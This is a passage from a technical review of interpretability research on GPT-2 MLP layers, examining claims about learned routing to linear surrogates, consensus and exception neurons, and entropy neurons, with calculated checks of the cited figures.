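The router sends 40% of tokens to the surrogate with less than a 1% increase in perplexity, but choosing the tokens at random might achieve the same. If replacing the layer for all tokens raises perplexity by a fraction c, replacing it for a random share p should raise it by about (1 + c)ᵖ − 1. Across layers 2 to 15 of GPT-2 Medium, c ranges from 1.6% to 2.5%, so replacing one of these layers for a random 40% of tokens would raise perplexity by between about 0.6% and just under 1%.

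(These are rough estimates, because replacing the output for one token also affects later tokens through attention in the layers above.)

Balogh compares his gates with the unmodified model and with full replacement, but not with random routing at the same rate. The table gives estimates of the missing comparison for the first layer of four models, based on some of his figures.

| Model, layer 0 | Cost of full replacement | Tokens sent to the surrogate | Cost with the gate | Estimated cost at random |
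|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 1.77% | 53.5% | 0.43% | 0.9% |
| Pythia-160M | 16.9% | 18.0% | 1.57% | 2.9% |
| Pythia-410M | 9.5% | 34.9% | 1.29% | 3.2% |
| Pythia-1B | 27.1% | 8.2% | 0.13% | 2.0% |

The gate does better than the estimate in every case. This also seems true at layer 9 of GPT-2 Medium, where the gate sent 35% of tokens to the surrogate and lowered perplexity by 0.10%, while random routing should have raised perplexity by 0.6% to 0.9%. These results come from the best of several gates, so they may be slightly inflated, and they have no error bars. But the gaps are large enough to suggest that the gates pick out some of the tokens the surrogate handles badly, despite their low AUC.

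The Pythia results also complicate the conclusion about token identity. Pythia's first MLP takes only the current token as input, so a gate there can route only by token identity. If that gate beats random routing, token identity must carry some useful information at that layer. But the gate may be picking out tokens that were rare or missing in the surrogate's sample rather than tokens that need nonlinearity.

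Other researchers have run random controls on learned routers, with mixed results. In *What Layers When* (2025), a method called GateSkip learns which tokens can skip parts of a layer. On tests that required a Llama model with 3 billion parameters to write out its answers, GateSkip scored 49.0 with 20% of the computation removed, and random skipping scored 0.5. On tests that only compare the probabilities of given answers, the gap was much smaller, with GateSkip at 38.8 and random skipping at 34.7 with 15% removed. GateSkip's training also raised the model's score on the written-answer tests from 36.5 to 49.0 before it skipped anything. Some of GateSkip's advantage over random skipping may therefore come from training the model to tolerate skipping.

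The type of random control also matters. *Self-Routing* (2026) reports that random routing was substantially worse than a learned router in a mixture-of-experts version of GPT-2. But taking the experts' scores directly from entries of the token's vector, with no trained router, was competitive even when those entries were chosen at random. A coin flip for each token tests whether the choice depends usefully on the input, and Balogh's experiment needs this control first. A frozen random router like Smithline and Mascioli's instead tests whether learning the choice adds anything.

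### A router that can see the answer

Alizadeh and colleagues measured how much better a perfect choice of MLP could be. Each of the 12 layers in their model had a large MLP and a small one a sixteenth as wide, and during training they chose between the two by coin flip for each token. After training, they searched the possible combinations of large and small MLPs for each token and kept the one that gave the lowest loss on the actual next word. They call this procedure an oracle because it uses the next word, which a router doesn't have when the model is generating text.

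The oracle used the large MLP in just one layer per token and reached a lower perplexity than the model with large MLPs in all 12 layers. A router trained in the usual way had a perplexity much closer to that of the best of 100 random patterns than to the oracle's.

The oracle's advantage comes partly from luck. Suppose two versions of a layer have the same average loss, but on each token the second's loss is either 0.1 higher or 0.1 lower than the first's, with equal probability. Choosing the better one after seeing the next word lowers the average loss by 0.05, even though the input contains no information about which to choose. The gain increases when there are more combinations to choose from. Alizadeh and colleagues suggest this is one reason the oracle did best with six large MLPs, which it could arrange in 924 ways.

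The gap between a trained router and an oracle is therefore a poor estimate of how much a better router could gain. For the same reason, Balogh's negative δ values don't by themselves show that the full MLP was the wrong choice for those inputs.

### Whether the nonlinear layers were harmful

Balogh makes a stronger claim, that the nonlinear MLPs in some of the middle layers of GPT-2 Medium were "actively harmful". In his first test, he permanently replaced MLPs with frozen linear maps, one at a time, starting at layer 12 and working outward. After each replacement he fine-tuned the other layers for 50 steps. Perplexity fell from 27.17 to 24.79 after the first replacement and 24.65 after the second. It was back at 27.17 after the fifth and had reached 46.71 after the twelfth.

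In a longer experiment, he replaced the MLPs in layers 10 to 13 and fine-tuned the model for 2,000 steps on Wikipedia text. Perplexity rose by 17.9% immediately after the replacement, but after fine-tuning it was 10.2% below the original model's.

The original model had no extra training on Wikipedia text, so these comparisons don't separate the effect of removing the nonlinearity from the effect of fine-tuning. Whipp controlled for this by giving the original MLP the same fine-tuning as its linear replacement. In layer 1 of GPT-2 Small, fine-tuning only the linear map for 200 steps lowered perplexity by 6.92 points from a base of 64.25, while fine-tuning the original MLP lowered it by 20.70. In layer 10, the fine-tuned linear map left perplexity 2.02 points above the base, while the fine-tuned MLP lowered it by 20.39. A fine-tuned linear layer can therefore beat the original model and still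 do much worse than the original MLP with the same fine-tuning.

Balogh's last experiment includes a similar control, and has two phases. In the first, he replaced layers 10 to 13 and fine-tuned as before. In the second, he froze the model and spent another 3,000 steps training gates that mixed the output of the linear map with that of the MLP:

output = g(x) · MLP(x) + (1 − g(x)) · (Wx + b)

| Version of GPT-2 Medium | Change in perplexity on Wikipedia text |
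|---|---|
| Two-phase gating | −17.3% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, all MLPs intact | −14.8% |
| Linear maps in layers 10 to 13, with continued fine-tuning | −13.5% |

Once both versions had been fine-tuned, the model with its MLPs intact did slightly better than the one with linear maps. This contradicts the claim that these MLPs were harmful. The control does support the claim that replacing four of them makes the model only slightly worse on Wikipedia text, if the rest of the model can adapt.

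Two-phase gating beat ordinary fine-tuning by about 3% in perplexity. This doesn't show that the MLPs were harmful, because the gated model still uses them. The average gate value was 0.356, so the gates typically blended the two outputs instead of picking one. The gated model also has four extra linear maps, with about 4 million parameters in total, and 262,000 gate parameters. Testing whether choosing by token matters would require comparing the gated model with a version that uses the same fixed blend for every token.

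Perplexity on LAMBADA was 38.6% above the original after the 2,000-step run and 19.7% above it after two-phase gating. Balogh attributes the 38.6% increase to specialization on Wikipedia text during fine-tuning, not to the linear maps. His measurements make this doubtful, because LAMBADA perplexity had already risen by 36.7% right after the replacement, before any fine-tuning. The same replacement raised perplexity on Wikipedia by only 17.9%, so the linear maps, which he had fitted to Wikipedia text, were a much worse substitute for the MLPs on LAMBADA's fiction. Fine-tuning brought the LAMBADA increase down to 23.7% after 200 steps, but it then rose again, so specialization probably contributed later.

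### Two kinds of token or one long tail

The best hint in Balogh's data that there are two kinds of token is the shape of the distribution of δ. If 90% of tokens have a δ within 0.05 of zero and 5% have one above 0.45, no more than 5% can lie in between. But he gives the 90% figure as a general one, without tying it to layer 12, where he measured the 0.45. Values near zero are also common wherever the model already predicts the next word with high confidence, so a gap in δ could reflect differences in how predictable the text is, even if the MLP processes all of it the same way.

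Research on skipping whole layers also suggests that need is a matter of degree. In *AVERT*, Zheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained routers for Llama models that decide, token by token, whether to run each layer or replace it with a small adapter. The user sets a budget, such as 60% of layers on average. Letting tokens differ in how many layers they used produced better text than pushing every token toward the same number, which suggests that some tokens benefit more than others from extra computation. But they also found that the same token, at the same position in a fixed text, could run a layer on a low budget and skip it on a higher one, so whether a token needed a given layer depended partly on what the other layers had done. The routers skip attention along with the MLP, so this is only indirect evidence about nonlinearity.

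Balogh's data are best described as one continuum with a long tail. The harm from linearizing a layer is concentrated in a small share of tokens, and a gate can avoid some of it, but he found no cutoff, group of words or cluster of vectors that separates those tokens from the rest. Noise in δ could be obscuring a real division. If so, the division should be clearer in the divergence between the two predictions than in δ, appearing as a second peak among the tokens where the model is still unsure of the next word.

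## Consensus and exception neurons in GPT-2 Small

An external router revealed no clear division between easy and hard tokens. In *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (March 2026), Balogh looked for the division inside the layer, among the 3,072 hidden neurons of GPT-2 Small's last MLP, layer 11. He describes seven "consensus" neurons that are active for most tokens and one "exception handler", N2123, that becomes active when those seven are inactive. Balogh extended the account to 27 neurons in *Darkness Visible* (April 2026).

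This is the most detailed claim of routing in an ordinary MLP. Both preprints have a single author and concentrate on one small model and one kind of text, Wikipedia articles. Several checks below use figures marked as calculated, which Balogh doesn't give but which follow from his tables.

### Choosing the neurons

Balogh found the eight neurons in four steps:

1. He fitted a linear surrogate to the layer and measured the size of the nonlinear residual for each token.
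2. He picked out the quarter of tokens with the smallest residuals and the 5% with the largest.
3. For each neuron, he compared how often it fired in the two groups, counting it as firing when its output exceeded 0.1.
4. He kept the neurons with the largest differences.

The table shows how often each neuron fires across 500,000 tokens. The last column is calculated from the source's counts of how often each pair fires together.

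| Neuron | Smallest residuals | Largest residuals | When N2123 fires (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| N2123 | 0.4% | 80.7% | 100% |
| N2 | 99.1% | 26.1% | 32% |
| N2361 | 93.2% | 22.6% | 39% |
| N2460 | 86.1% | 19.8% | 25% |
| N2928 | 80.4% | 16.2% | 33% |
| N1831 | 79.9% | 17.7% | 15% |
| N1245 | 82.3% | 20.8% | 22% |
| N2600 | 74.7% | 16.1% | 40% |

Balogh picked these neurons because they track the size of the residual, so they are bound to track one another to some extent. They are also bound to track the length of the layer's output, which includes the residual. Finding a pattern is therefore weak evidence for routing, and the case depends on the pattern's strength and form.

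### The consensus levels

Balogh then sorted all the tokens by how many of the seven consensus neurons fire, a number he calls the consensus level. At each level he measured how often N2123 fires, how long the MLP's output vector is, and how much perplexity rises when he sets the whole output to zero.

| Consensus neurons firing | Share of tokens | N2123 fires | Output length | Perplexity with the MLP | Increase without it | Share of the MLP's total benefit (calculated) |
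|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 7 | 2.3% | 94.7% | 194 | 5.4 | 43.3% | 5.2% |
| 1 of 7 | 3.8% | 83.6% | 156 | 7.3 | 32.6% | 6.9% |
| 2 of 7 | 3.8% | 56.5% | 126 | 12.2 | 31.6% | 6.7% |
| 3 of 7 | 5.2% | 24.4% | 102 | 20.3 | 26.7% | 7.9% |
| 4 of 7 | 10.6% | 10.3% | 89 | 19.5 | 19.1% | 11.9% |
| 5 of 7 | 19.1% | 4.5% | 82 | 39.1 | 17.6% | 19.8% |
| 6 of 7 | 29.2% | 1.4% | 76 | 49.3 | 14.7% | 25.6% |
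| 7 of 7 | 25.9% | 0.5% | 70 | 39.5 | 10.1% | 15.9% |

The seven neurons clearly do not fire independently. If they did, at their usual rates, about 23 of the 500,000 tokens would be at level 0 (calculated), but Balogh counted 11,358.

But the table looks more like one continuous range of tokens than two kinds. The share of tokens rises to a single peak at level 6, and ten times as many tokens sit at levels 1 to 4 as at level 0, whereas two kinds would put many tokens near 0 and many near 7, with few in between. The output length also falls gradually. A single continuous quantity that pushes all eight neurons up or down could produce a table like this.

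The last column shows each level's share of the total reduction in loss from the MLP. A level's reduction is its number of tokens times the logarithm of the ratio between the two perplexities. Levels 5 to 7 account for about 61% of the total, and level 0 for about 5%. The MLP reduces loss most per token where consensus breaks down, but most of the total reduction comes from ordinary tokens because there are so many of them.

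### Exclusivity and base rates

Balogh reports that N2123 is 93% to 98% "mutually exclusive" with each consensus neuron. This percentage is the share of tokens on which only one of the two neurons fires, out of those on which at least one does. It is 95.7% for N2123 and N2.

Most of the 95.7% exclusivity between N2 and N2123 comes from how rarely N2123 fires. It fires for 11.3% of tokens, and N2 fires for 78.3%. If they were independent, both would fire for 8.8% of tokens and at least one for 80.8%, giving an exclusivity of 89% (calculated). That is the baseline for judging the 95.7%. The two neurons fire together 58.7% less often than they would if independent, so there is a real effect beyond the baseline.

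N2 also fires on 32% of the tokens where N2123 fires. On average, about two of the seven consensus neurons are active when N2123 fires, compared with about five over all tokens (calculated). The two branches of the hard if-statement that Balogh describes would never run together, so "a strong negative correlation" is a better description.

Raising the firing threshold from 0.1 to 1.0 raises average exclusivity to 99.3%. Both sides fire less often at the higher threshold, though, and would be about 95% exclusive even if they fired independently (calculated), so the increase doesn't necessarily mean the switch is sharper.

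Balogh ran two controls. In one, he drew 1,000 random sets of seven frequently firing neurons and one rarely firing neuron:

- On exclusivity, 220 of the 1,000 random sets beat the real one.
- On the ratio between the longest and shortest average output, 10 beat it.
- On the drop in the rare neuron's firing rate from level 0 to level 7, none did. The real drop is 94.3 percentage points, and the best random set reached 53.5.

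The last result is impressive, but the comparison favors the real set. Balogh searched all 3,072 neurons for those that differ most between the two groups of tokens, but drew the random neurons without such a search. A fairer control would run the same search on another quantity, such as word frequency, and measure the drop for the neurons it selects. It would also include rare neurons as active as N2123, whose rate of 11.3% is just above the 1% to 10% range he drew from.

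Balogh's other control was a GPT-2 Small with random, untrained weights. N2123 fired for about 78% of tokens at every consensus level, and the output length didn't vary. Balogh concludes that training creates the pattern. That is probably true, but N2123 is an arbitrary neuron in an untrained network. To test the claim, he would have to choose new neurons in that network by the same four steps.

### Removing the layer and removing N2123

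Zeroing the whole layer raises perplexity by 43.3% at consensus level 0 and by 10.1% at level 7. Balogh calls this "causal validation". It shows that the MLP's output matters more, per token, at low consensus, but not that the consensus neurons cause the difference, because he changed the layer and only observed the consensus level.

The test also can't show that high-consensus tokens take a linear path, because Balogh zeroed the layer instead of replacing it with the linear surrogate.

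When Balogh zeroed N2123 alone, perplexity changed by less than 0.1% at every consensus level. Forcing the neuron on for high-consensus tokens had no measurable effect. He compares N2123 to a display that counts votes, because removing the display doesn't change the election.

The network's architecture rules out a stronger role for N2123, since each neuron's gate depends only on its own pre-activation. N2123 therefore can't "trigger" the other neurons, to use Balogh's word from elsewhere in the preprint, and the consensus neurons can't suppress it. It can only add its own output vector to the residual stream. If the layer makes a decision, that decision must already be present in the input that all its neurons receive.

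### Whether the MLP does harm at high consensus

Balogh also claims that the MLP is useless or slightly harmful when consensus is high. In *Darkness Visible*, he measured how the MLP changes the probability of the correct next word. On average, the MLP raises it by 0.014 at consensus level 4, but lowers it by 0.004 at level 5 and by 0.020 at level 7. He suggests that skipping the MLP at full consensus would save computation and improve predictions.

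His own ablation contradicts this, because removing the MLP raises perplexity at every level, including level 7. The two measures can disagree because perplexity is much more sensitive to very bad predictions than average probability is. Suppose the model without the MLP gives the correct word a probability of 0.9 on one token and 0.001 on another, and the MLP changes these to 0.8 and 0.01. The average probability falls from 0.45 to 0.41, but perplexity also falls, from 33 to 11. An MLP that makes the model less confident would produce this combination.

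The effect of skipping the MLP can be calculated from the March table. Layer 11 is the last layer, so its output for one token affects only the prediction made at that token, and the losses add up. Skipping the MLP at level 7 would raise overall perplexity by about 2.5%, and skipping it at all three levels where Balogh calls it harmful would raise perplexity by about 10%.

### Reading the neurons as on or off

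Balogh argues that the routing is binary, since a classifier does as well with the neurons' on/off values as with their exact outputs. He trained a logistic regression to predict whether a token is among the quarter with the largest nonlinear residuals. It was right 79.2% of the time with on/off values and 78.8% with exact outputs.

Always answering "no" would be right 75% of the time, and the on/off values remove only about a sixth of the errors that this guess makes (calculated). The exact outputs do no better, so turning them into on/off values loses little, but their improvement over always answering "no" was small to begin with.

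Also, the test used a different set of neurons from the consensus set. Its eight neurons were chosen to separate slightly nonlinear tokens from the most linear ones, and only N2600 is in both sets.

When he predicted the length of the layer's output instead, the exact values reached an R² of 0.36 and the on/off values only 0.22. Balogh takes this as evidence that the routing decision is binary while the signal being routed is continuous. A simpler explanation may be that one test predicted a yes-or-no outcome and the other an amount, and using on/off values naturally loses less accuracy when the outcome is also yes-or-no.

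His decision trees gave similar results. Besides the three-question tree described earlier, he fitted a deeper one that sorted tokens into five levels of nonlinearity. It was right 34.7% of the time, against a baseline of 25.2%. A few neurons carry some information about how nonlinear the layer will be, but they leave most of the variation unexplained.

### Three groups of layers

Balogh repeated the search in all 12 layers and divided them into three groups:

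- **Layers 0 to 3.** Layers 1 to 3 each have one "gateway" neuron, which fires mainly for slightly nonlinear tokens, but no consensus neurons. Layer 0 has one consensus neuron and an exception neuron.
- **Layers 4 to 6.** He found neither kind of structure.
- **Layers 7 to 11.** Each layer has an exception neuron. The number of consensus neurons is one in layer 7, three in layers 8 and 10, and seven in layer 11. He lists none for layer 9.

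He says this structure "crystallizes" with depth, but the evidence is much weaker outside layer 11. Layer 7 has one consensus neuron and therefore only two consensus levels, so the steady gradient he reports there means only that the value at one level is larger than at the other. He also reports a steady gradient for layer 9 but doesn't say which neurons define its levels.

Balogh suggests that the structure appears where nonlinearity is most needed, because the average residual is about 8 to 12 in the first four layers and rises to 44 in layer 11. But this residual is an absolute length, so it grows with the layer's whole output. By Whipp's linear R², which corrects for that, layer 11 is more linear than any of layers 3 to 10. The most elaborate consensus structure is therefore in a fairly linear layer with a large output.

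### The 27-neuron account

In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh looked at which other layer 11 neurons are active when N2123 fires strongly. He sorted 20 exception neurons, including N2123, into three groups and zeroed each group in turn. These 20 and the seven consensus neurons make up the 27 neurons.

| Group | Neurons | Balogh's description | Share of output length on exception tokens | Perplexity when zeroed |
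|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 5 | Pushes toward common words such as "the" and "in" | 54% | +0.2% |
| Differentiators | 10 | Suppresses wrong candidates and repairs word fragments | 23% | +1.3% |
| Specialists | 5 | Detects paragraph and clause boundaries | 4% | −0.3% |
| All exception neurons | 20 | | | +2.1% |

A 2.1% increase in perplexity is large for twenty neurons, which make up less than 1% of the layer. But zeroing the whole layer raises perplexity by 16.9%, so these neurons account for only about 13% of its benefit (calculated). Balogh accepts that the roughly 3,040 remaining neurons are "not individually legible". The named neurons could at most explain when the layer acts, leaving most of what it does unexplained.

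The Core group also gives reason to doubt that a longer output means heavier processing. It supplies over half of the output's length on exception tokens but has almost no effect on perplexity. So much of the rise from 70 to 194 in the consensus table may come from a few neurons with long output vectors.

Balogh calls the Core a "fused mega-neuron" because its members nearly always fire together. In the closest pair, both neurons fire on 99.8% of the tokens where at least one does. He compares this with about 90% for two independent neurons that each fire on 95% of tokens. But two independent neurons that each fire on 99.9% of tokens would also reach 99.8% (calculated).

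Some of them may well be that active. In an appendix, Balogh compares how often each of the 27 neurons fires when the exception path is active with how often it fires overall. The ratio is between 0.98 and 1.01 for 15 of them, apparently including the Core neurons other than N2123. A neuron that fires for at least 90% of exception tokens and has a ratio of about 1 must fire for around 90% or more of all tokens. These neurons may still respond more strongly to exceptions, but they also fire when the exception path is inactive.

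He also found that N2123's output vector has a cosine similarity of 0.84 with the average output vector of the consensus neurons, so the two push the prediction in a similar direction. Their outputs add up to a V shape, so they can't cancel into a straight line as the two exclusive neurons do in the case described earlier. The similarity also makes it harder to call the consensus and exception neurons "qualitatively different computational paths".

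### Knowledge neurons

The April preprint also challenges the argument by Dai and colleagues, in "Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" (2022), that particular MLP neurons store particular facts. Dai and colleagues studied BERT, a model that reads text in both directions, and found the neurons with integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each neuron contributes to the correct answer.

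Balogh applied the method to layer 11 of GPT-2 Small with 20 factual prompts. On average, 7.3 of a prompt's 20 highest-scoring neurons were among his 27, compared with 0.18 expected by chance, and many of the same neurons were in the top 20 for nearly every prompt. When he zeroed each prompt's top 20 neurons, the probability of the correct answer rose by 8 percentage points on average, with increases for 17 of the 20 prompts. He concludes that these neurons are "routing infrastructure" and don't store facts.

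The first half of his evidence is good. A neuron that scores highly for Paris, Jupiter and gold can't be where the model stores any one of those facts, and removing a store of facts shouldn't make the answers more likely.

Balogh tested only the last layer, so his wider conclusion needs more support. He cites 2023 work by Geva and colleagues which found that MLPs in the middle layers do promote correct answers. He writes that knowledge reaches layer 11 "via attention", but the residual stream also contains everything the eleven earlier MLPs have added. Even if the neurons he tested don't store knowledge, that doesn't show that they route it, because neurons that come up for every prompt and push toward common words could simply be making the model's predictions more cautious.

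### A rival account of the same neurons

Two years before Balogh's preprints, *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gave this explanation for six neurons in the same layer of the same model. At least four of them are also among Balogh's 20 exception neurons. N2123 and N2910 are in his Core group, and N584 and N2378 are in his Differentiators.

Stolfo and colleagues use the name "entropy neurons" for last-layer neurons that have unusually long output vectors but hardly favor any word over another. This is odd, because little remains for the last layer to do except choose a word. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next words, so high entropy means low confidence. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) had already described neurons of this type.

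Entropy neurons act through the final layer normalization, which rescales the residual stream before the model converts it into word probabilities. A few directions in the stream have almost no effect on this conversion, and entropy neurons write mainly to those directions. Their output makes the residual vector longer without changing the part that affects the probabilities. Normalization then shrinks the whole vector, including that part.

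For example, suppose the useful part has length 3 and an entropy neuron adds a perpendicular vector of length 4. The total length grows from 3 to 5, so after normalization the useful part is only 60% as large as it would have been. A 3-point gap between the scores of the top word and the runner-up shrinks to 1.8. The top word stays the same, but the odds between the two fall from about 20:1 to about 6:1.

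Stolfo and colleagues tested whether entropy neurons act through normalization by fixing each neuron at its average value, once as usual and once with the normalization factor held constant. For 100 random neurons, the effect on the loss was about the same both times. For the entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, about 80% of the effect came through normalization. They also ran text that repeats a 100-token passage, which makes the model very confident the second time. All four shared neurons changed their activity markedly. Capping N2378 at its earlier average reduced the entropy by up to 70%, so N2378 normally makes the model less confident. Capping N2123 raised the entropy slightly, so N2123 may do the opposite in repeated text.

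This account explains several of Balogh's results better than routing does. It predicts that the Core neurons will add a great deal of length but have little effect on perplexity, and that the MLP can lower the average probability of the correct word while improving perplexity. It may also explain why zeroing N2123 seems to do nothing. A neuron that adjusts confidence helps when the model is wrong and hurts when it is right, so the two effects can nearly cancel in an average. Stolfo and colleagues avoided this cancellation by averaging the absolute size of each change.

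Both accounts could be true, since a neuron that adjusts confidence could also signal that a token is unusual. But Stolfo and colleagues used interventions to show how the neurons they studied affect the output, whereas Balogh's evidence for N2123's role is a correlation. He doesn't discuss their paper in either preprint.

### Where the two preprints disagree

The March and April preprints analyze the same layer on the same kind of text, but they give different basic facts about it.

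| | March 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| N2123 fires, threshold 0.1 | 11.3% of tokens | 70.9% of tokens |
| N2123 fires, threshold 1.0 | 6.2% | 11.3% |
| N2 fires, threshold 0.1 | 78.3% | 88.4% |
| Tokens at consensus level 0 | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| Typical tokens at level 0 | Function words such as "a" and "the" | Paragraph breaks and rare word fragments |
| Layers with the structure | 0 and 7 to 11 | 11 only |

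A change of definition probably explains part of this. In March, Balogh counted a neuron as firing when its output was above 0.1. In April, he ignored the sign, so an output of −0.12 also counted. GELU gives outputs below −0.1 for pre-activations between about −1.5 and −0.25 (calculated), where the gate is mostly closed. Under the April rule, many neurons with mostly closed gates would count as firing, which would raise the rates and leave fewer tokens at level 0.

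Ignoring the sign can't explain the whole discrepancy. GELU never goes below about −0.17, so the sign makes no difference at a threshold of 1.0, yet the preprints give N2123 rates of 6.2% and 11.3% at that threshold. In April, Balogh also reports that N2123's outputs form two separate clusters, a large one around 0.3 and a smaller one above 1.5. Two clusters would be the best evidence so far for two kinds of token. But according to the March figures, only 3.4% of tokens give N2123 an output between 0.1 and 0.5, which is too few for a large cluster around 0.3. One of the two sets of measurements must be wrong, or they must describe different quantities.

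The tokens at level 0 can't be the same in the two preprints either. In the March preprint, perplexity at level 0 without the MLP was 7.7, so the model's most likely next word must have had an average probability of at least 0.13 (calculated). In April, Balogh puts that probability at 0.057 and says it is lowest at level 0. The tokens where consensus breaks down are therefore the most predictable ones in the March preprint and the least predictable in the April one. His March explanation is also doubtful, because the word after "a" or "the" is usually hard to guess.

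The disagreement about earlier layers has a clearer cause. In April, Balogh searched automatically for groups of neurons that fire together and found nothing comparable to the Core in layers 0 to 10. But the same search also failed in layer 11, where the best pair it found scored 0.12. The 0.998 figure comes from neurons he already knew about. Because the search missed the Core in the layer where he says it exists, it can't show that earlier layers lack a similar structure.

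Balogh's account of how he chose the consensus neurons also changed between March and April. In April, he writes that each of them fires for more than 75% of tokens, but by the March counts, three of the seven don't, and N2600 fires for only 57% (calculated). The labels also changed. He labelled N2460 "content words" in March, but in April he describes it as responding to words such as "an", "into" and "per". He had warned in March that nobody had independently checked the labels.

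### Larger models and replication

Balogh writes that the pattern "does not replicate at larger scales". He looked for it in layer 11 of GPT-2 Medium and layer 35 of GPT-2 Large, using the same neuron numbers as in GPT-2 Small. In GPT-2 Medium, N2123 fired for about 2% of tokens at every consensus level he lists.

These tests can't show whether the pattern replicates, because a neuron's number is an arbitrary label. Swapping two neurons along with all their weights leaves a layer's output unchanged, so there is no reason to expect neuron 2123 to have the same function in two models. Balogh acknowledges this in an appendix and leaves a proper search to future work. Layer 11 is also in the middle of GPT-2 Medium's 24 layers, whereas in April he predicted that the structure would appear in the last layer.

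Entropy neurons show how a proper test could work. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) searched the last layer of GPT-2 Medium for neurons with a long output vector and an even effect on all words. The top three were N1083, N1108 and N3144, so GPT-2 Medium has the same kind of neuron as GPT-2 Small, under different numbers. Fixing any of the three at its average value raised the loss. The researchers then replaced every layer normalization in the model with a fixed linear rescaling and retrained it briefly, and the effect of these neurons disappeared. This strongly supports the idea that entropy neurons work through normalization.

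They made the same change to GPT-2 Small and released the result. If N2123 and its neighbors mainly adjust confidence, they should have much less effect in that version. If they mark a real division between tokens, the consensus pattern should remain.

Balogh calls the main alternative to his own view the capacity hypothesis. A layer with 3,072 neurons may be too narrow to compute a smooth function well, so training forces it into sharp switching. Wider layers, with 4,096 neurons in GPT-2 Medium and 5,120 in GPT-2 Large, could be smoother. Routing would then be a way for small models to save space, and finding it in them would be weak evidence about large ones. He proposes testing this by training narrower models, where the pattern should get stronger, and by pruning larger ones, where it should return.

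The hypothesis is reasonable, but no evidence supports it yet, because the tests that reused neuron numbers can't show that the pattern fades with size. It also conflicts with his April prediction that deeper models will have an equivalent structure in their last layer. Repeating the original four-step search in the last layers of GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large would test both ideas and would take little computing power.

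Nobody else seems to have done this yet. A search of preprints for these neurons found only Balogh's two papers. He has released his code and data, so other researchers could start by settling how often N2123 fires.

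## Testing gating against smooth function approximation

In his March preprint, Balogh argues for routing after looking for switches in GPT-2 Small and also for smoothness, which he reports he did not find. He reasons that if a layer approximated a smooth function, a polynomial should be able to fit its nonlinear residual, and he takes the failure of such fits as a sign of discrete decisions.

### Fitting polynomials to the residual

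The test had three steps:

1. He took 100,000 tokens and kept the 10% with the largest nonlinear residuals.
2. He reduced each token's 768-number input to its 50 principal components, the directions in which the inputs vary most. These hold over 95% of the variance.
3. He fitted polynomials of degree 2 to 7 to the residual on 70% of the remaining tokens and tested them on the other 30%.

R² was at most 0.06 at layer 9 and 0.26 at layer 11. At layer 9, higher-degree fits did worse than lower-degree ones. Adding information about the three tokens on either side did not help.

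These scores are low, but a polynomial's score is a poor measure of how discrete a function is. The table shows the scores the same kind of fit would get on three simple functions of a normally distributed number u, with unlimited data. As in Balogh's test, R² is calculated on what remains after the best linear fit.

| Function | Description | R² at degree 3 (calculated) | R² at degree 7 (calculated) |
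|---|---|---|---|
| \|u\| | A branch at zero | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| 1 if u is positive, otherwise −1 | A yes-or-no decision | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| cos(4u) | A smooth wave | below 0.001 | 0.006 |

The two functions that involve a decision score far higher than the one that doesn't. A low-degree polynomial can approximate a curve with one bend fairly well, however sharp the bend, but not a curve that rises and falls several times.

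Keeping only the tokens with the largest residuals makes this worse. For cos(4u), the top 10% would all have outputs within about 0.01 of either 1 or −1, so a smooth wave would look like a switch with two settings.

### Too many terms for the data

A polynomial in 50 variables with every product included has 1,326 terms at degree 2, 23,426 at degree 3 and about 264 million at degree 7. Balogh had about 7,000 tokens to fit them with.

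If the residual were a cubic function of the 50 components, with its weight spread evenly over all the terms, 7,000 tokens could determine only about 30% of it, so even a cubic fit would score around 0.3. For a degree-7 function, the score would be close to zero. The test could still rule out a quadratic function of these components, since 7,000 tokens are enough to fit its 1,326 terms.

The preprint doesn't specify which terms the fits included. At degree 7, a full table of terms for 7,000 tokens would have almost two trillion entries, so he can't have built one directly. Mathematical shortcuts can avoid the table, but he doesn't mention using one. He may have used only powers of single components, such as x₁² and x₁³, and left out products such as x₁x₂. If so, the test would miss even the simplest interactions. If x₁ and x₂ are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, powers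 of each explain none of the variance in x₁x₂.

His robustness checks fit this guess. At degree 3, R² stayed between 0.028 and 0.043 whether he used 10, 20, 50 or 100 components. A full cubic grows from 286 terms to 176,851 over that range, which ought to have changed the score. Without cross terms, it would grow only from 31 terms to 301. Alternatively, the residual may depend mostly on directions outside the first 100 components, since a direction with little variance can still determine whether a neuron's gate opens.

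### Clusters and paragraph breaks

Balogh anticipated part of this problem. A layer might follow several smooth functions, one for each group of tokens, so he sorted the high-residual tokens at layer 9 into clusters and fitted a polynomial to each. He tried five clustering methods, based on the inputs, the directions of the residuals, or both. The best single cluster reached an R² of 0.021, and the average R² was negative for all five methods. He concludes, "The nonlinearity is not a mixture of smooth functions."

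This result counts against simple routing at least as much as against smoothness. A layer that sends tokens down a few paths, each with its own nearly linear map, is a mixture of smooth functions. If the clusters matched the paths, the fits should have worked very well. Either the clusters were wrong, the layer has no small set of paths, or splitting 7,000 tokens into groups left too little data for each polynomial.

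Balogh found one exception, the tokens that mark paragraph breaks at layer 11. A cubic reached an R² of 0.45 on them, and replacing the MLP's output with the cubic's lowered perplexity by 0.1%, which is within the noise. He interprets paragraph breaks as a single routing condition with a single outcome that happens to look like a polynomial. The smooth account also predicts this exception. Paragraph breaks are always the same token, so their inputs probably cover a smaller part of the space, and any smooth function looks more like a low-degree polynomial over a smaller range.

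The result of his test on function words is harder to explain with the smooth account, because dividing them into 2 to 16 groups never gave a positive score on held-out tokens. But the fit to the training tokens kept improving as he added groups, which usually means there was too little data.

### Approximating a layer without sampling

Belrose and Rigg calculate the best-fitting polynomial directly from a layer's weights, which avoids the shortage of data. They assume the inputs follow a normal distribution with a known mean and covariance, or a mixture of such distributions. The calculation for a linear fit is short enough to follow in full.

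As before, the best linear map is W = C_yx · C_xx⁻¹, so the only difficult part is the covariance between the layer's outputs and its inputs. Stein's lemma provides it:

1. Let u be a standard normal number with density φ(u). The slope of this density is −u · φ(u), so integration by parts gives E[u · f(u)] = E[f′(u)] for any reasonably well-behaved function f. (E means the average.)
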